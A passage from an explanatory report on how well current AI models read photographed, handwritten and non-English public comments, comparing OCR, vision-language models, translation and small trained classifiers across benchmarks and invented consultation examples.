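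| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Wikipedia pages | 97.50 | 71.69 | −25.81 |
| Liu and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | All 1,500 | 81.9 | 80.3 | −1.6 |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | All 1,500 | 69.5 | 57.8 | −11.7 |
| Liu and colleagues | InternVL3.5-241B | All 1,500 | 71.9 | 58.2 | −13.7 |

The loss depends heavily on the model and the task, and large models can still lose a lot. InternVL3.5-241B, one of the largest models in the table, lost more than most of the small models that Liu and colleagues tested. VTCBench, a 2025 experiment they cite, had already found large losses for most models and a very small loss for Gemini 3 Pro.

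The results for GPT-5.2 are hard to reconcile. Its MMLU score barely dropped in one experiment, but in the other it lost 13 points on general-knowledge questions without pictures. Its score on the text version of those questions was also lower, at 83.2%, so the two experiments probably differed in their settings or in the difficulty of their questions. Small changes in the prompt also affect accuracy. GPT-5.2 scored 96.51% on GSM8K when the whole prompt was in the image, but 85.14% when the instruction was given as text and only the problem was in the image. A comment pipeline would normally use the second arrangement.

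#### Two explanations for the loss

Sun and colleagues argue that the models can mostly read the pictures but reason less about them. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote 618 characters on average when the question was text and 32 when it was a picture, so it skipped the working. The team sorted 4,195 wrong answers by type. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of the errors on text and 16.7% on pictures, while the shares for faulty knowledge and faulty logic hardly changed. They then trained the model on its own correct worked answers, paired with pictures of the questions, and its GSM8K score on pictures rose from 30.71% to 92.72%. The training didn't change the image encoder, so the encoder must already have been passing on enough information to solve the problems.

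Liu and colleagues emphasize reading more. They ran the pictures through separate OCR programs and gave the resulting text to the same models, so their study is the most direct comparison of OCR with image input.

| What the model received | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 59.1 | 59.3 |
| Picture of the text | 52.3 | 50.2 |
| Text from Tesseract, a long-established OCR program | 33.2 | 35.4 |
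| Text from PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, a recent one | 56.0 | 56.9 |

Good OCR recovered more than half of the loss, but poor OCR gave much worse results than sending the image. The questions included formulas and code, which Tesseract often misreads, so the gap would probably be smaller for typed letters.

The two explanations apply to different tasks. Arithmetic problems need many steps, so a model that skips them does badly. Deciding whether a letter opposes a rule takes little calculation, and Imbue found that GPT-4's labels were as good or better when it wasn't asked to reason first. Reading errors are likely to matter more than skipped steps when a model sorts comments. Sun and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.238) between how many words a model misread and how well it answered from pictures. They suggest that misreading a few crucial words may matter more than the overall error rate.

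An operator can also have the vision-language model transcribe the image first, then label the transcript in a separate request. In tests by Sun and colleagues, this raised InternVL3-8B's score on GSM8K from 42.53% to 87.87% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 96.51% to 68.16%. Asking for both steps in a single request produced even worse results for several models, and InternVL3-8B scored zero. An operator can only tell whether either arrangement is better by trying it on their own letters.

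Models lose more accuracy on pictures of objects than on pictures of words. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaced words such as "cards" or "gas tank" in written questions with images of those objects. Accuracy fell by an average of 19.6 points across 42 models. Models trained to reason at length lost 10.1 points, and the others lost 25.5. The loss was much smaller when the words were replaced with pictures of the same words. This suggests that a tenant's photograph of a broken boiler may be harder for a model to interpret than a photograph of her letter about it.

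### How well current models read

Older figures are a poor guide to how well current models extract content from images. *Toward a Machine Bertin* (2026), an essay on how machines read charts, cites an older result from a test called CharXiv, on which people scored 80.5% and GPT-4o 47.1%. *Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro transcribed 27 of 41 files of old German patents more accurately than research assistants had, though the model also invented part of one patent's title.

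*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 28 September 2026) is the newest broad comparison. On recognizing text in images, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 98.1, people scored 98.0, and the other five leading models scored between 93.8 and 97.5. On documents and charts, GPT-6 Astra scored 92.8 and people scored 89.3. The team used the strongest reasoning setting available for each task, so an agency that runs a cheaper setting on thousands of files may get less accurate results.

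#### Photographed pages

Those scores don't measure accuracy on badly photographed pages. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) tested 58 models on three versions of the same 1,475 computer-generated pages: clean images, images with simulated damage, and real recaptures such as phone photographs, photographed screens and compressed screenshots. Its score, out of 100, averages accuracy on text, tables and formulas. On average, models scored 3.34 points lower on the simulated damage than on the clean images, and 11.61 points lower on the real recaptures.

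| Model | Clean pages | Real recaptures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleOCR, a specialist document reader | 87.16 | 69.08 | −18.08 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.99 | 75.27 | −7.72 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 79.97 | 75.73 | −4.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.15 | 61.59 | −12.56 |

TeleOCR was the best of all 58 on clean pages but not on photographs, so an agency that tests only clean PDFs might choose the wrong software for photographed letters. Some errors are hard to notice because the output looks like ordinary text. One program left the word "Hazelnut" out of a list of ingredients on a photographed, creased menu, though it had read the clean version correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed a growth figure from +11% to 112% on a page with uneven lighting.

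#### Handwriting

*WildHandBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 500 real handwritten documents, including letters, medical records and classical calligraphy. Two thirds are in Simplified Chinese and 29% are in English. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 18 models tested, at 71.85%, compared with 77.09% for people. The difference came from tables and formulas. On running text, which is what most letters contain, the model transcribed more accurately than people did, though the team thinks this is partly because models follow the required format better. GPT-6 Astra was not tested.

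Their most useful finding for an operator is that most of the models' errors looked like guesses from language habits. For each passage a model got wrong, the team used a separate language model to compare how predictable the wrong and correct versions were as text, and they counted the error as a guess if the wrong version was more predictable. Such guesses made up 63–91% of the models' errors and 49% of people's. People tended to leave an illegible word out, while models filled it in. The formula weights each error by the length of what the model wrote, so a word the model leaves out adds nothing to the figure.

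#### Other scripts

Scores for other scripts vary much more between systems. The usual measure is the character error rate, which is the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the transcript, divided by the length of the correct text. In *METATR* (2026), the rate for Arabic was 13.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, 16.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, 62.2% for GPT-5.1 and 195% for DeepSeek-OCR. The rate can exceed 100% because a system can produce more wrong characters than the page contains. In an extreme case from *ATHAAR* (2026), a test on medieval Arabic manuscripts, Gemini 3 Flash returned 4,037 characters for an 11-character line in which the scribe had stretched one stroke for decoration.

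*MORE* (2026) compares systems that read documents in many languages. For Swedish, six of seven systems scored above 90 out of 100. For Armenian, the best of the seven scored 60.19 and the worst 1.38, and several systems also had low scores for Tamil and Telugu. In *MDPBench* (2026), which covers 17 languages, the scores of open models dropped by an average of 14.0% on non-Latin scripts and 17.8% on photographed pages, while Gemini 3 Pro held up relatively well. These models are several months old, and newer ones may have improved. An agency that expects letters in Armenian should still test Armenian, because a system that reads Swedish well may read Armenian badly.

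#### Charts

Results on charts depend on how the questions were chosen. *Chartography* (2026) has 100 tasks that experts wrote about charts from their own work, and the best model setup passed 45.0% of trials. This is far below the 92.8 for GPT-6 Astra on documents and charts, but *Chartography* deliberately uses tasks that leading models found difficult. A good current model can probably read a simple bar chart of rents in a tenant's comment, but it may not be able to read an engineering chart from a trade association.

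### A letter that loses the word "not"

An invented example shows how these errors affect a single comment. A tenant types "see attached" and attaches a photograph of a short letter:

"I have rented a flat on Mill Street for eleven years. I do not support the proposed rule on notice periods. Please take my view into account."

The paper has a crease through the word "not". The pipeline has to label the letter as supporting the rule, opposing it or unclear.

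If the pipeline ignores images, the model receives only the text "see attached". The correct label for that text would be "unclear", but the model may assign another. The inventory's flag would identify this letter.

OCR software drops the creased word and returns "I do support the proposed rule on notice periods." The model then labels the comment as supporting the rule, which matches the text it received. The transcript is missing four of 141 characters, counting the space, so its character error rate is 2.8%, which is good by most standards. If this were the only error in a three-page letter, the rate would be far below 1%. A longer letter would probably also give reasons for opposing the rule, and the model might infer the right label from those, but this comment gives none.

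If a vision-language model receives the photograph, it may make out enough of the creased word to answer "opposes". Or it may read the sentence without the word, since "I do support" is grammatical, and answer "supports". The operator can't tell from the label which happened.

Most routine checks would miss the OCR error.

| Check | Result for the OCR transcript |
|---|---|
| Is the text empty or garbled? | Passes, because it is clean English |
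| Is the text long enough for one page? | Passes, at 137 characters for a short letter |
| Is the label on the allowed list? | Passes |
| Did the OCR software report low confidence in any word? | Probably passes, because a missing word has no score |
| Does a second, independent reading of the photograph agree? | Fails if the second reading contains "not" |
| Does a person who reads the photograph agree with the label? | Fails |

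To check the OCR text, the pipeline asks a vision-language model for a second transcript of the photograph. The model isn't shown the OCR text, because it might repeat the same mistake. Software then compares the two transcripts word by word. It should flag any difference in "not", "no", "never" or a number, however small the overall difference is. A person then looks at the photograph as well as the two transcripts before deciding on the label.

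Two programs can miss the same word under a bad crease, so the operator also needs someone to read a random sample of the photographs on which the two transcripts agree. The housing consultation had 210 scanned or photographed printed letters, most a page or two long, so one person could instead read every original in a day or two.

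## Understanding comments in languages other than English

Extracting the text of a comment does not guarantee that the model will understand it. In the invented housing consultation, the pipeline extracted every word of 140 typed comments in Spanish and 12 in romanized Tigrinya. The team let the model label the Spanish comments and sent the Tigrinya ones to a translator. Tests from 2026 mostly support that decision, but they use exam questions, published articles and short test passages, which are written differently from tenants' comments.

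### Why accuracy differs between languages

The best-supported explanation is the amount of training text in each language. Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark from the language-services company RWS, reports that 41% of the pages in a recent crawl were in English, 4.7% in Spanish and 0.001% in Tigrinya. The language-identification software probably missed some Tigrinya, but even if the true share were ten times higher, Spanish would still have over 400 times as many pages.

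The text available in low-resource languages is often poor. *Lost in Translation* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023), a survey for the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, describes web data full of machine translation and pages labelled as the wrong language. Much of the clean text comes from Wikipedia, parliamentary proceedings and the Bible. A model that learned a language from those sources has had little training on everyday text such as complaints about landlords.

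Models partly make up for having little text in one language by applying what they learned in another, which is called transfer. In *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages*, Nicholas and Bhatia give the example of a model that has never seen the Turkish words for "rain" and "umbrella" together. It can still connect them if it has learned which English word each one matches and that the two English words often appear together. Transfer works best between similar languages. mBERT, an older Google model, coped better with Swiss German, which resembles German, than with Uyghur, which is distant from every language with much digital text.

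Transfer can also carry assumptions from English into languages where they don't fit. According to the 2023 survey, Spanish writers tend to use more adjectives and analogies describing extreme situations than English writers. A system that judges emotion by English habits may therefore rate a Spanish comment as angrier than a Spanish reader would. This matters if an agency asks the model how strongly each commenter opposes a rule.

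Models also make errors on dialect, because most digital text is in the standard written form of a language. Tests favor the standard form too. Burkert and colleagues included only languages with a settled spelling and a widely accepted standard, which ruled out Kurdish, and they tested Arabic in its formal written variety. A good score for Arabic is therefore weak evidence that a model can understand a comment written in Moroccan dialect.

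Some people mix languages in one message, as in "Mi landlord subió la renta without notice". A large model may handle this sentence well, since it was trained on both languages. The greater risk may come earlier in the pipeline, where software that assigns each comment one language could label this one either Spanish or English. A language filter would then keep or delete the comment based on that label.

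### Scripts, tokens and romanized spelling

A tokenizer is software that cuts text into tokens. Its developers usually build its vocabulary from the strings of characters that occur most often in the training text. Common English words therefore get a token each, while a word in a script that is rare in that text may be split into single letters, or even into the bytes that encode each letter.

Burkert and colleagues measured how many tokens per character various tokenizers use for other languages, relative to English. The table applies their averages to one sentence. The token counts are estimates based on the common rule of thumb of four characters per token in English.

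| Sentence | Characters | Tokens per character, relative to English | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| My rent is very high. | 21 | 1 | 5 |
| Mi alquiler es muy alto. (Spanish) | 24 | About 1.1 | 7 |
| ክራይ ገዛይ ኣዝዩ ክቡር እዩ። (Tigrinya), Google's tokenizer | 19 | 3.4 | 16 |
| The same, Mistral's or NVIDIA's tokenizer | 19 | 10 or more | About 48 |

The Tigrinya sentence is the shortest of the three in characters but needs the most tokens. It takes up 49 bytes and becomes 48 tokens, so the tokenizer is splitting it almost byte by byte. Cost also depends on the provider. Burkert and colleagues calculate that the same text in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, can cost about six times as much with one provider's tokenizer as with another's.

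Longer sequences cost more because developers charge by the token. They also take up more of the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. A pipeline that cut every comment off at 500 tokens would keep about 2,000 characters of an English comment, but with the least efficient tokenizers it would keep only about 200 characters of a Tigrinya one. An operator who sets such a limit should check how it affects comments in every language they receive.

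A high token count is much weaker evidence of low accuracy. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) compared reading comprehension in 18 languages and found no conclusive link between the number of tokens a language needs and the accuracy lost. With so few languages, an inconclusive result doesn't rule out an effect. Languages that need many tokens also tend to have little training text, so it is hard to tell which of the two causes the errors.

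Romanized spelling shows why a low token count can mislead. One person might type the Tigrinya sentence as "kray gezay azyu kbur eyu" and another as "kiray gezay aziyu kibur iyu". A Latin letter takes one byte, so a tokenizer that works on bytes needs at most 24 tokens for the first version, about half the estimate for the original script. But romanized Tigrinya is rare in training text, and the model has to recognize each word in several spellings. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page advises developers who use its Claude models to submit text in its native script for the best results.

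Non-Latin scripts are less of a problem for language models than they used to be. Nicholas and Bhatia reported in 2023 that multilingual models generally struggled with them, but da Silva and Eicher found no conclusive effect. Claude models now score nearly as well in Arabic and Korean as in French on the exam questions described next.

### Exam questions in many languages

Researchers usually compare a model's performance across languages by asking it the same questions in each one. Many of these tests are based on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam that Sun and colleagues used to compare text with pictures of text. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) extended it to 42 languages. Some of the original questions assume knowledge of a particular culture, so a wrong answer may have nothing to do with language. Professional and community annotators therefore labelled questions as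 culturally sensitive or not (*Multilingual European Language Models*, 2025). *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach with a harder exam, MMLU-Pro, in 29 languages.

A test called INCLUDE avoids translation by taking its questions from local exams, but this means the questions differ between languages. If the German questions are about driving rules and the French ones about something else, a difference in scores may only show that one subject is harder.

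The most recent figures from a model developer are Anthropic's. Its table gives each model's Global-MMLU score in 14 other languages as a percentage of its English score. Six of those languages are shown below. Of the four models, Fable 5.2 has the highest scores and Haiku 5.5 is the smallest.

| Claude model | Spanish | Arabic | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
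| Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.3% | 98.5% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

The difference between the best and worst of the 14 languages is 1.3 points for Fable 5.2 and 11.1 points for Haiku 5.5. The gaps are largest for small models, which an agency with 100,000 comments will be tempted to use to save money. The percentages also make the gaps look smaller than they are. If a model answered 92% of the questions correctly in English, a relative score of 87.0% in Yoruba would mean 80% correct, so its wrong answers would rise from 8% to 20%.

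The table shows the models at their best because Anthropic ran them at the highest effort setting, which costs more per answer, and left out questions that its safety filters blocked or that went unanswered (up to 1.7% of questions for any score). The table also omits many languages that Global-MMLU covers, and it has no figure for agencies that expect comments in Tigrinya.

Earlier editions of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* suggest rapid progress. Yoruba scores ranged from 46.1–78.9% of the English score, depending on the model, in the October 2025 edition to 52.7–80.3% in the June 2026 edition. Both used a different translation of MMLU from the current edition, so some of the later improvement may come from the change of test.

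#### Why a good exam score is not enough

In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) argue that multilingual exams mostly measure knowledge and reasoning. They tested three open models, each with and without extended reasoning. These six versions ranked in a similar order on INCLUDE, a multilingual exam, and MMLU-Pro, which is in English, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean an identical order). They also sorted one model's INCLUDE errors by hand. In Bengali and Chinese, the model had understood the question but lacked the knowledge to answer it in over 96% of the errors.

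Six versions are too few for a precise correlation, but the sorted errors directly support the argument. They are mildly encouraging for comment analysis, because a comment usually contains the facts the model needs to label it. However, a model that understands only half of an exam question can sometimes still pick the right answer by combining what it knows with the options given, and it has no such help with a tenant's account of her own flat.

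Exam questions also leave out most of what makes comments hard to read. The questions are edited and have one correct answer, while commenters make spelling mistakes, write in dialect, switch languages and leave things unsaid. A Global-MMLU score can help an operator rule out a model that is clearly weak in a language, but it doesn't measure a model's error rate on comments in that language.

### Tests closer to reading a comment

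Da Silva and Eicher's experiment resembles a comment pipeline more closely, because the model had to read a passage in another language and answer in English. They took 150 articles that professionals had translated into up to 17 other languages. They asked five models from different companies the same English questions about each version, so only the language of the passage changed.

The main score measured how many words an answer shared with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the harder questions, it averaged 0.456 when the passage was in English. In the 16 languages other than English and Portuguese, the average was 0.078 lower, or about 17%. Scores generally fell more for languages with fewer digital resources, though they fell less for Swahili than for Portuguese.

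The 17% figure probably overstates the loss of understanding. Portuguese has plenty of digital text, yet it scored 0.061 below English, and the other languages averaged only 0.016 below Portuguese. Part of the gap between Portuguese and English may come from the scoring. A model can copy words from an English passage into its answer, but it has to choose its own English words when the passage is in Portuguese, and a correct paraphrase loses points. The largest losses were on questions that asked the model to extract or reorganize stated facts, which fits this explanation.

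Other results from the study are less reassuring. The loss was 0.152 on questions written by people instead of software. When human judges compared pairs of answers and had a preference, they chose the answer based on the better-resourced language 61.6% of the time. But the judges agreed poorly with each other when they rated answers one at a time, so the human evidence is better for the direction of the effect than for its size.

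#### Translation there and back

M-GATE measures how much meaning survives translation. A model translates an English passage into another language and back, and three smaller models score how well the new English version keeps the original meaning. On a sample of 300, their average scores agreed well with those of three professional linguists. The table shows the average score on the 50 hardest passages for all the models tested. The best possible score is 1.

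| Language | Share of web pages | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| German | 5.98% | 0.88 |
| Portuguese | 2.53% | 0.89 |
| Maltese | 0.003% | 0.74 |
| Guarani (Paraguay) | 0.001% | 0.31 |
| Quechua (Peru) | 0.001% | 0.30 |
| Fijian | 0.0001% | 0.29 |

Across 29 languages, the score rose with the logarithm of a language's share of web pages (a correlation of 0.86). Maltese is the main exception. Burkert and colleagues suggest that its status as an official EU language has produced carefully translated texts that models can learn from. An operator therefore can't predict a model's accuracy in a language from its share of web pages alone.

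The results support treating widely used and low-resource languages separately. Across the study's models, released between May 2024 and June 2026, the trend for widely used languages rises only from 0.82 to 0.85, because there was little left to gain. For low-resource languages it rises from 0.33 to 0.51, and the best recent models reach about 0.74. Despite this large improvement, even the best models lose meaning in translation much more often in these languages than in German. Skorobogat and colleagues found a similar gap in their own translation test, in which leading open models scored above 88 out of 100 on widely used languages and below 50 on low-resource ones. On that test, a score under 80 means human review is needed.

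A model's fluent writing can hide these weaknesses. Burkert and colleagues also asked models whether single sentences contained a grammatical error. The two best models were right about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test was unusually hard because linguists had picked sentences that fooled other models. Grammar matters to agencies because in many languages a word ending shows who did what to whom, and a model that misses the ending can misread a tenant's sentence.

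### How the 2023 survey has held up

Nicholas and Bhatia wrote their survey shortly after the release of GPT-4, and much of the research they drew on used far smaller models. They said that multilingual models performed much worse in languages such as Hindi and Portuguese, and in low-resource ones such as Swahili. The best models no longer do much worse on exam questions in these languages. Anthropic's table shows that the gap for Yoruba depends on the model. The M-GATE scores for Guarani, Quechua and Fijian suggest that models still perform much worse in the least-resourced languages.

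They also argued that models can't work equally well in every language. A model has limited capacity, so each added language leaves less room for the distinctive features of the others. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. In M-GATE, newer models did much better in low-resource languages without getting worse in widely used ones. The trade-off hasn't prevented progress, but it may still exist, because newer models also differ in size and training.

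Their criticism of testing is less dated. They complained that OpenAI had evaluated GPT-4 in 26 languages using only tests translated from English. Three years later, Anthropic's language table is still based on an extended version of an English exam.

Exams also can't show whether a model understands local context. The Basque word for "dove", *uso*, can be an insult, but a model that relies on English may associate it with peace. A comment about housing may use a local nickname for an estate or a benefit, and a model may translate the words correctly without knowing what they refer to.

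### Three ways to process a non-English comment

An operator can give the original comment to the model, translate it into English first, or use a small model trained for that language. The published evidence is strongest for widely used languages, and little of it covers comments of any kind, so the operator will need to try the options on some of the comments they receive.

#### Classifying the original

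The script places the Spanish comment in the usual English prompt, and the model returns an English label. This avoids losing information in a separate translation step and requires no changes to the pipeline. The small gaps in Anthropic's table make this a reasonable starting point for a widely used language and a strong model.

The instructions can stay in English. When Burkert and colleagues wrote the instructions in the language of the text but asked for an English answer, they got more answers that their software couldn't interpret. Anthropic recommends telling the model which languages to expect in the input and output.

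The drawback is that an English-speaking analyst would see no sign that a label was wrong. This procedure may also involve a kind of translation inside the model. Skorobogat and colleagues found that models nearly always wrote out their reasoning in English, even when they answered in another language.

#### Translating first

An agency can use a translation system or a language model to translate comments into English, then have a classifier label the English text. This lets the agency use one prompt for all comments, and every analyst can read the translations. But staff who don't know the original language can't tell whether a translation is right, and a fluent one will look trustworthy even if it's wrong.

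There is little direct evidence on whether translating first improves accuracy. *Multilingual Language Understanding on MMLU ProX-Lite*, a page on the benchmark results site Wizwand, lists scores for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI.

| Language | Original questions | Translated first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 74.1 | 77.8 | +3.7 |
| Korean | 73.9 | 76.3 | +2.4 |
| Spanish | 77.3 | 78.6 | +1.3 |
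| Bengali | 75.6 | 76.1 | +0.5 |
| German | 77.8 | 77.7 | −0.1 |
| Japanese | 77.4 | 76.0 | −1.4 |
| English | 77.4 | 78.2 | +0.8 |

The English score also changed by 0.8 points, even though English questions need no translation, so differences of about that size are probably noise. Translation seems to have helped in Arabic and Korean. These are second-hand figures for one small model on exam questions, and a stronger model would have less to gain from translation.

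Translation errors are often hard to spot because they leave the main facts intact. Burkert and colleagues tested leading models on 133 passages to see what gets lost. Numbers, dates and idioms mostly survived. The most consistent failure was losing track of who did what when a passage involved two people of the same gender. One translation changed "she dismissed his concerns" to "the concerns were dismissed".

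Suppose a tenant describes an argument between her brother and the landlord, and writes that "he" had reported the damp months earlier. If the translation gives only that the damp "had been reported", the model could not identify which man reported it. If the agency is counting tenants who told their landlord about damp, the model might mislabel this comment.

Models also have trouble with implied meaning. Passages that depended on it averaged 0.62 in M-GATE, compared with 0.79 for the simple control passages. In one of the paper's examples, the original says "I'm not saying he lied" and then remarks that his figures don't match the documents. A version that keeps both statements but sounds neutral loses the accusation. A sarcastic comment about how generous it is to give tenants two weeks' notice could similarly come out as praise.

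Languages also differ in what they require writers to specify. Hungarian has no gendered pronouns, so an English translation has to use "he" or "she". Nicholas and Bhatia show an older version of Google Translate producing pronouns that follow gender stereotypes. This would matter if an agency counted complaints by gender.

M-GATE may overstate the problem for agencies, because its models had to translate in both directions and an agency only needs translation into English. The test cannot show in which direction an error occurred. Operators who do translate should probably turn on the model's reasoning mode, which improved translation in all 27 of Burkert and colleagues' comparisons. More expensive models also tended to translate better.

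#### Training a small model for one language

Before large language models became common, developers usually trained a separate classifier for each language and task. They can now start from a small general model of one language, such as CamemBERT for French or SwahBERT for Swahili, and train it further on labelled examples. The model's vocabulary and training text come from that language, so it depends less on English. It is also cheap to run, and an agency can keep it on its own computers.

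According to Nicholas and Bhatia, models trained on a single non-English language generally performed worse in that language than the best English models did in English, because they were trained on less text. In some applications, multilingual models outperformed them even in that language. This evidence is from 2023 and predates all the current large models, so it doesn't show how the two types compare today.

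The main obstacle is getting labelled examples. A consultation on housing has its own categories, and nobody will have hundreds of Swahili comments already sorted into them. Developers sometimes machine-translate labelled English examples, but the small model then learns from "translationese", text that differs from what native speakers write, and may do worse on real comments. Training a small model makes most sense for a body that receives thousands of comments in one language every year and sorts them into the same categories each time.

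#### Choosing for the housing consultation

For the 140 Spanish comments, the team can have a strong model label the originals, then have a different model translate them into English and label the translations. The bilingual caseworker who already handles the handwritten letters reads every comment whose two labels differ and a random sample of the rest, since both models may get the same phrase wrong. Labeling the originals means that one label is based on the commenter's own words, and the translations let other staff read the comments.

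The 12 comments in romanized Tigrinya are too few to train a small model and too unlike the text in the published tests to trust a large one. A translator could probably finish them in a day, since none is longer than 1,500 characters. If 2,000 arrived, the team might use a model to convert them to Tigrinya script before labelling them, but the translator would have to check a sample of both the conversions and the labels.

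## Moderating posts in many languages and posts that combine images with text

When an online platform mislabels a post, it either removes something harmless or leaves abuse up for others to see, whereas an agency that mislabels a public comment still has the comment on file. Large platforms use classifiers for many moderation decisions because people can't read every post. A typical classifier gives each post a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to break a rule, and the platform removes posts that score at or above a chosen threshold.

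A classifier with a lower threshold for flagging posts catches more abuse but also removes more harmless posts. Researchers therefore report both recall, the share of harmful posts that the classifier catches, and precision, the share of flagged posts that are harmful. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either one is low.

### One threshold, two error rates

In an invented example, a platform tests its classifier on 1,000 English posts and 1,000 Maltese posts, with 100 harmful posts in each language. The classifier was trained on little Maltese, so it often gives harmful Maltese posts a middling score.

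| Language | Threshold | Harmful posts missed | Harmless posts removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.8 | 15 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 96.7% |
| Maltese | 0.8 | 60 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 93.1% |
| English | 0.5 | 5 of 100 | 63 of 900 | 93.2% |
| Maltese | 0.5 | 18 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 93.7% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the classifier misses four times as many harmful posts in Maltese as in English. Its accuracy is only 3.6 points lower in Maltese, because most posts are harmless and it classifies nearly all of those correctly. F1 shows the problem more clearly, at 0.84 for English and 0.54 for Maltese.

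If the platform lowers the Maltese threshold to 0.5, it catches another 42 harmful posts and removes another 36 harmless ones. That may be a good trade, but the platform still misses more abuse and removes more harmless posts in Maltese than it does in English at 0.8. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, and doesn't make the classifier better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones in a language it handles poorly.

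### Three prompted models on YouTube comments

A prompted language model that answers only yes or no has no visible threshold, but it can still tend to flag too much or too little. In *Moderating Harm*, Muminovic (2025) gave three models the same short prompt and 5,080 YouTube comments in English, Arabic and Indonesian. Two reviewers had judged 1,334 of the comments harmful.

| Model | Harmful comments missed | Harmless comments flagged | F1 |
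|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 212 (15.9%) | 143 (3.8%) | 0.863 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 167 (12.5%) | 354 (9.5%) | 0.818 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 373 (28.0%) | 83 (2.2%) | 0.808 |

Gemini and Claude have almost the same F1, but Gemini flagged more than four times as many harmless comments as Claude, and Claude missed more than twice as many harmful ones as Gemini. If a platform had removed only the comments that all three models flagged, it would have wrongly removed just 12, but it would have missed at least the 373 harmful comments that Claude missed.

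Many of the errors came from models taking words at face value. Gemini often flagged expressions of concern such as "please take care of yourself". Claude missed "Send this man back to Arkham", which calls someone insane by referring to the asylum in the Batman stories. A model needs similar cultural knowledge in every language it moderates.

The study is much less informative about Arabic and Indonesian than its description suggests. It has no separate results for either language, and Muminovic calls the data overwhelmingly English and warns against applying the findings to multilingual moderation. The reviewers also used translation tools to label some non-English comments, so they may have misread slang themselves. All the comments came from four videos that Muminovic chose because more than 20% of the comments in a pilot sample were abusive. On an ordinary video, where abuse is rarer,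 a larger share of the flagged comments would be harmless.

### A small trained model for Tigrinya

The evidence for Tigrinya is better. In *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings*, Gaim, Song and colleagues (2025) had nine native speakers label 13,717 YouTube comments as abusive or not. The team trained several small models on 12,317 of these and tested them on another 900, half of them abusive. It also tested large models on the same 900 comments, with and without a few labelled examples in the prompt. Each score below is the average of the F1 for abusive comments and the F1 for the rest.

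| Model | How the team used it | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| TiRoBERTa, built on Tigrinya text only | Trained on the labelled comments | 86.67 |
| AfroXLMR-Large, built on 76 languages | Trained on the labelled comments | 85.20 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, built on 100 languages | Trained on the labelled comments | 81.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Prompt with examples | 79.31 |
| GPT-4o | Prompt with examples | 72.06 |
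| GPT-4o | Prompt only | 71.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Prompt only | 59.20 |

TiRoBERTa is tiny next to GPT-4o or Claude, with 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The results resemble those for AfriHate, a set of tweets in 15 African languages. Gaim and colleagues note that trained multilingual models scored 74.5 on AfriHate, 18 points more than GPT-4o did when given examples.

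Poor knowledge of Tigrinya probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Claude's score rose by 20 points when the prompt contained a few examples, too few to teach it much of the language. The examples may have shown it what the annotators counted as abuse. Without examples, Claude's score also rose, from 59.20 to 72.02, when the team added the video's title and a description of its content.

LLaMA-3.2 3B, a small general-purpose model, made the opposite error to the classifier in the Maltese example. When given no examples, it labelled 96.9% of the Tigrinya comments as abusive, so a platform that used it would have removed almost all of them.

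Two features of the data make the trained models look better than they would on live comments. The first is that 50% of the test comments were abusive, compared with only 14.3% of a random sample. Suppose TiRoBERTa is wrong about 13% of the time on both abusive and harmless comments, which fits its score. Among 1,000 randomly chosen comments, it would catch 124 of the 143 abusive ones but also flag about 114 of the 857 harmless ones, so nearly half of the comments it flagged would be harmless. The model might still help choose which comments a moderator reads first, but it would be a poor choice for deleting comments automatically.

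The other feature is the script. About 64% of the Tigrinya comments the team collected contained romanized text, but only 30% of the labelled comments were in Latin letters or a mixture of scripts. If romanized comments are harder to classify, as their irregular spelling suggests, the error rate would be higher on YouTube than on the labelled comments.

The large models in this test are now old, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap. The dataset is public, so a platform can check by running a current model on the same 900 comments.

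### Luxembourgish comments over 11 years

A classifier that works at first can get worse as people's comments change. Ranasinghe, Plum and colleagues studied this in *Publish or Hold?* (2023), using comments from the website of RTL, Luxembourg's largest news provider. RTL's moderators had published some comments and held others back. The researchers trained eight models on comments from 2011 to 2021, then tested whether the models could predict the moderators' decisions in 2022.

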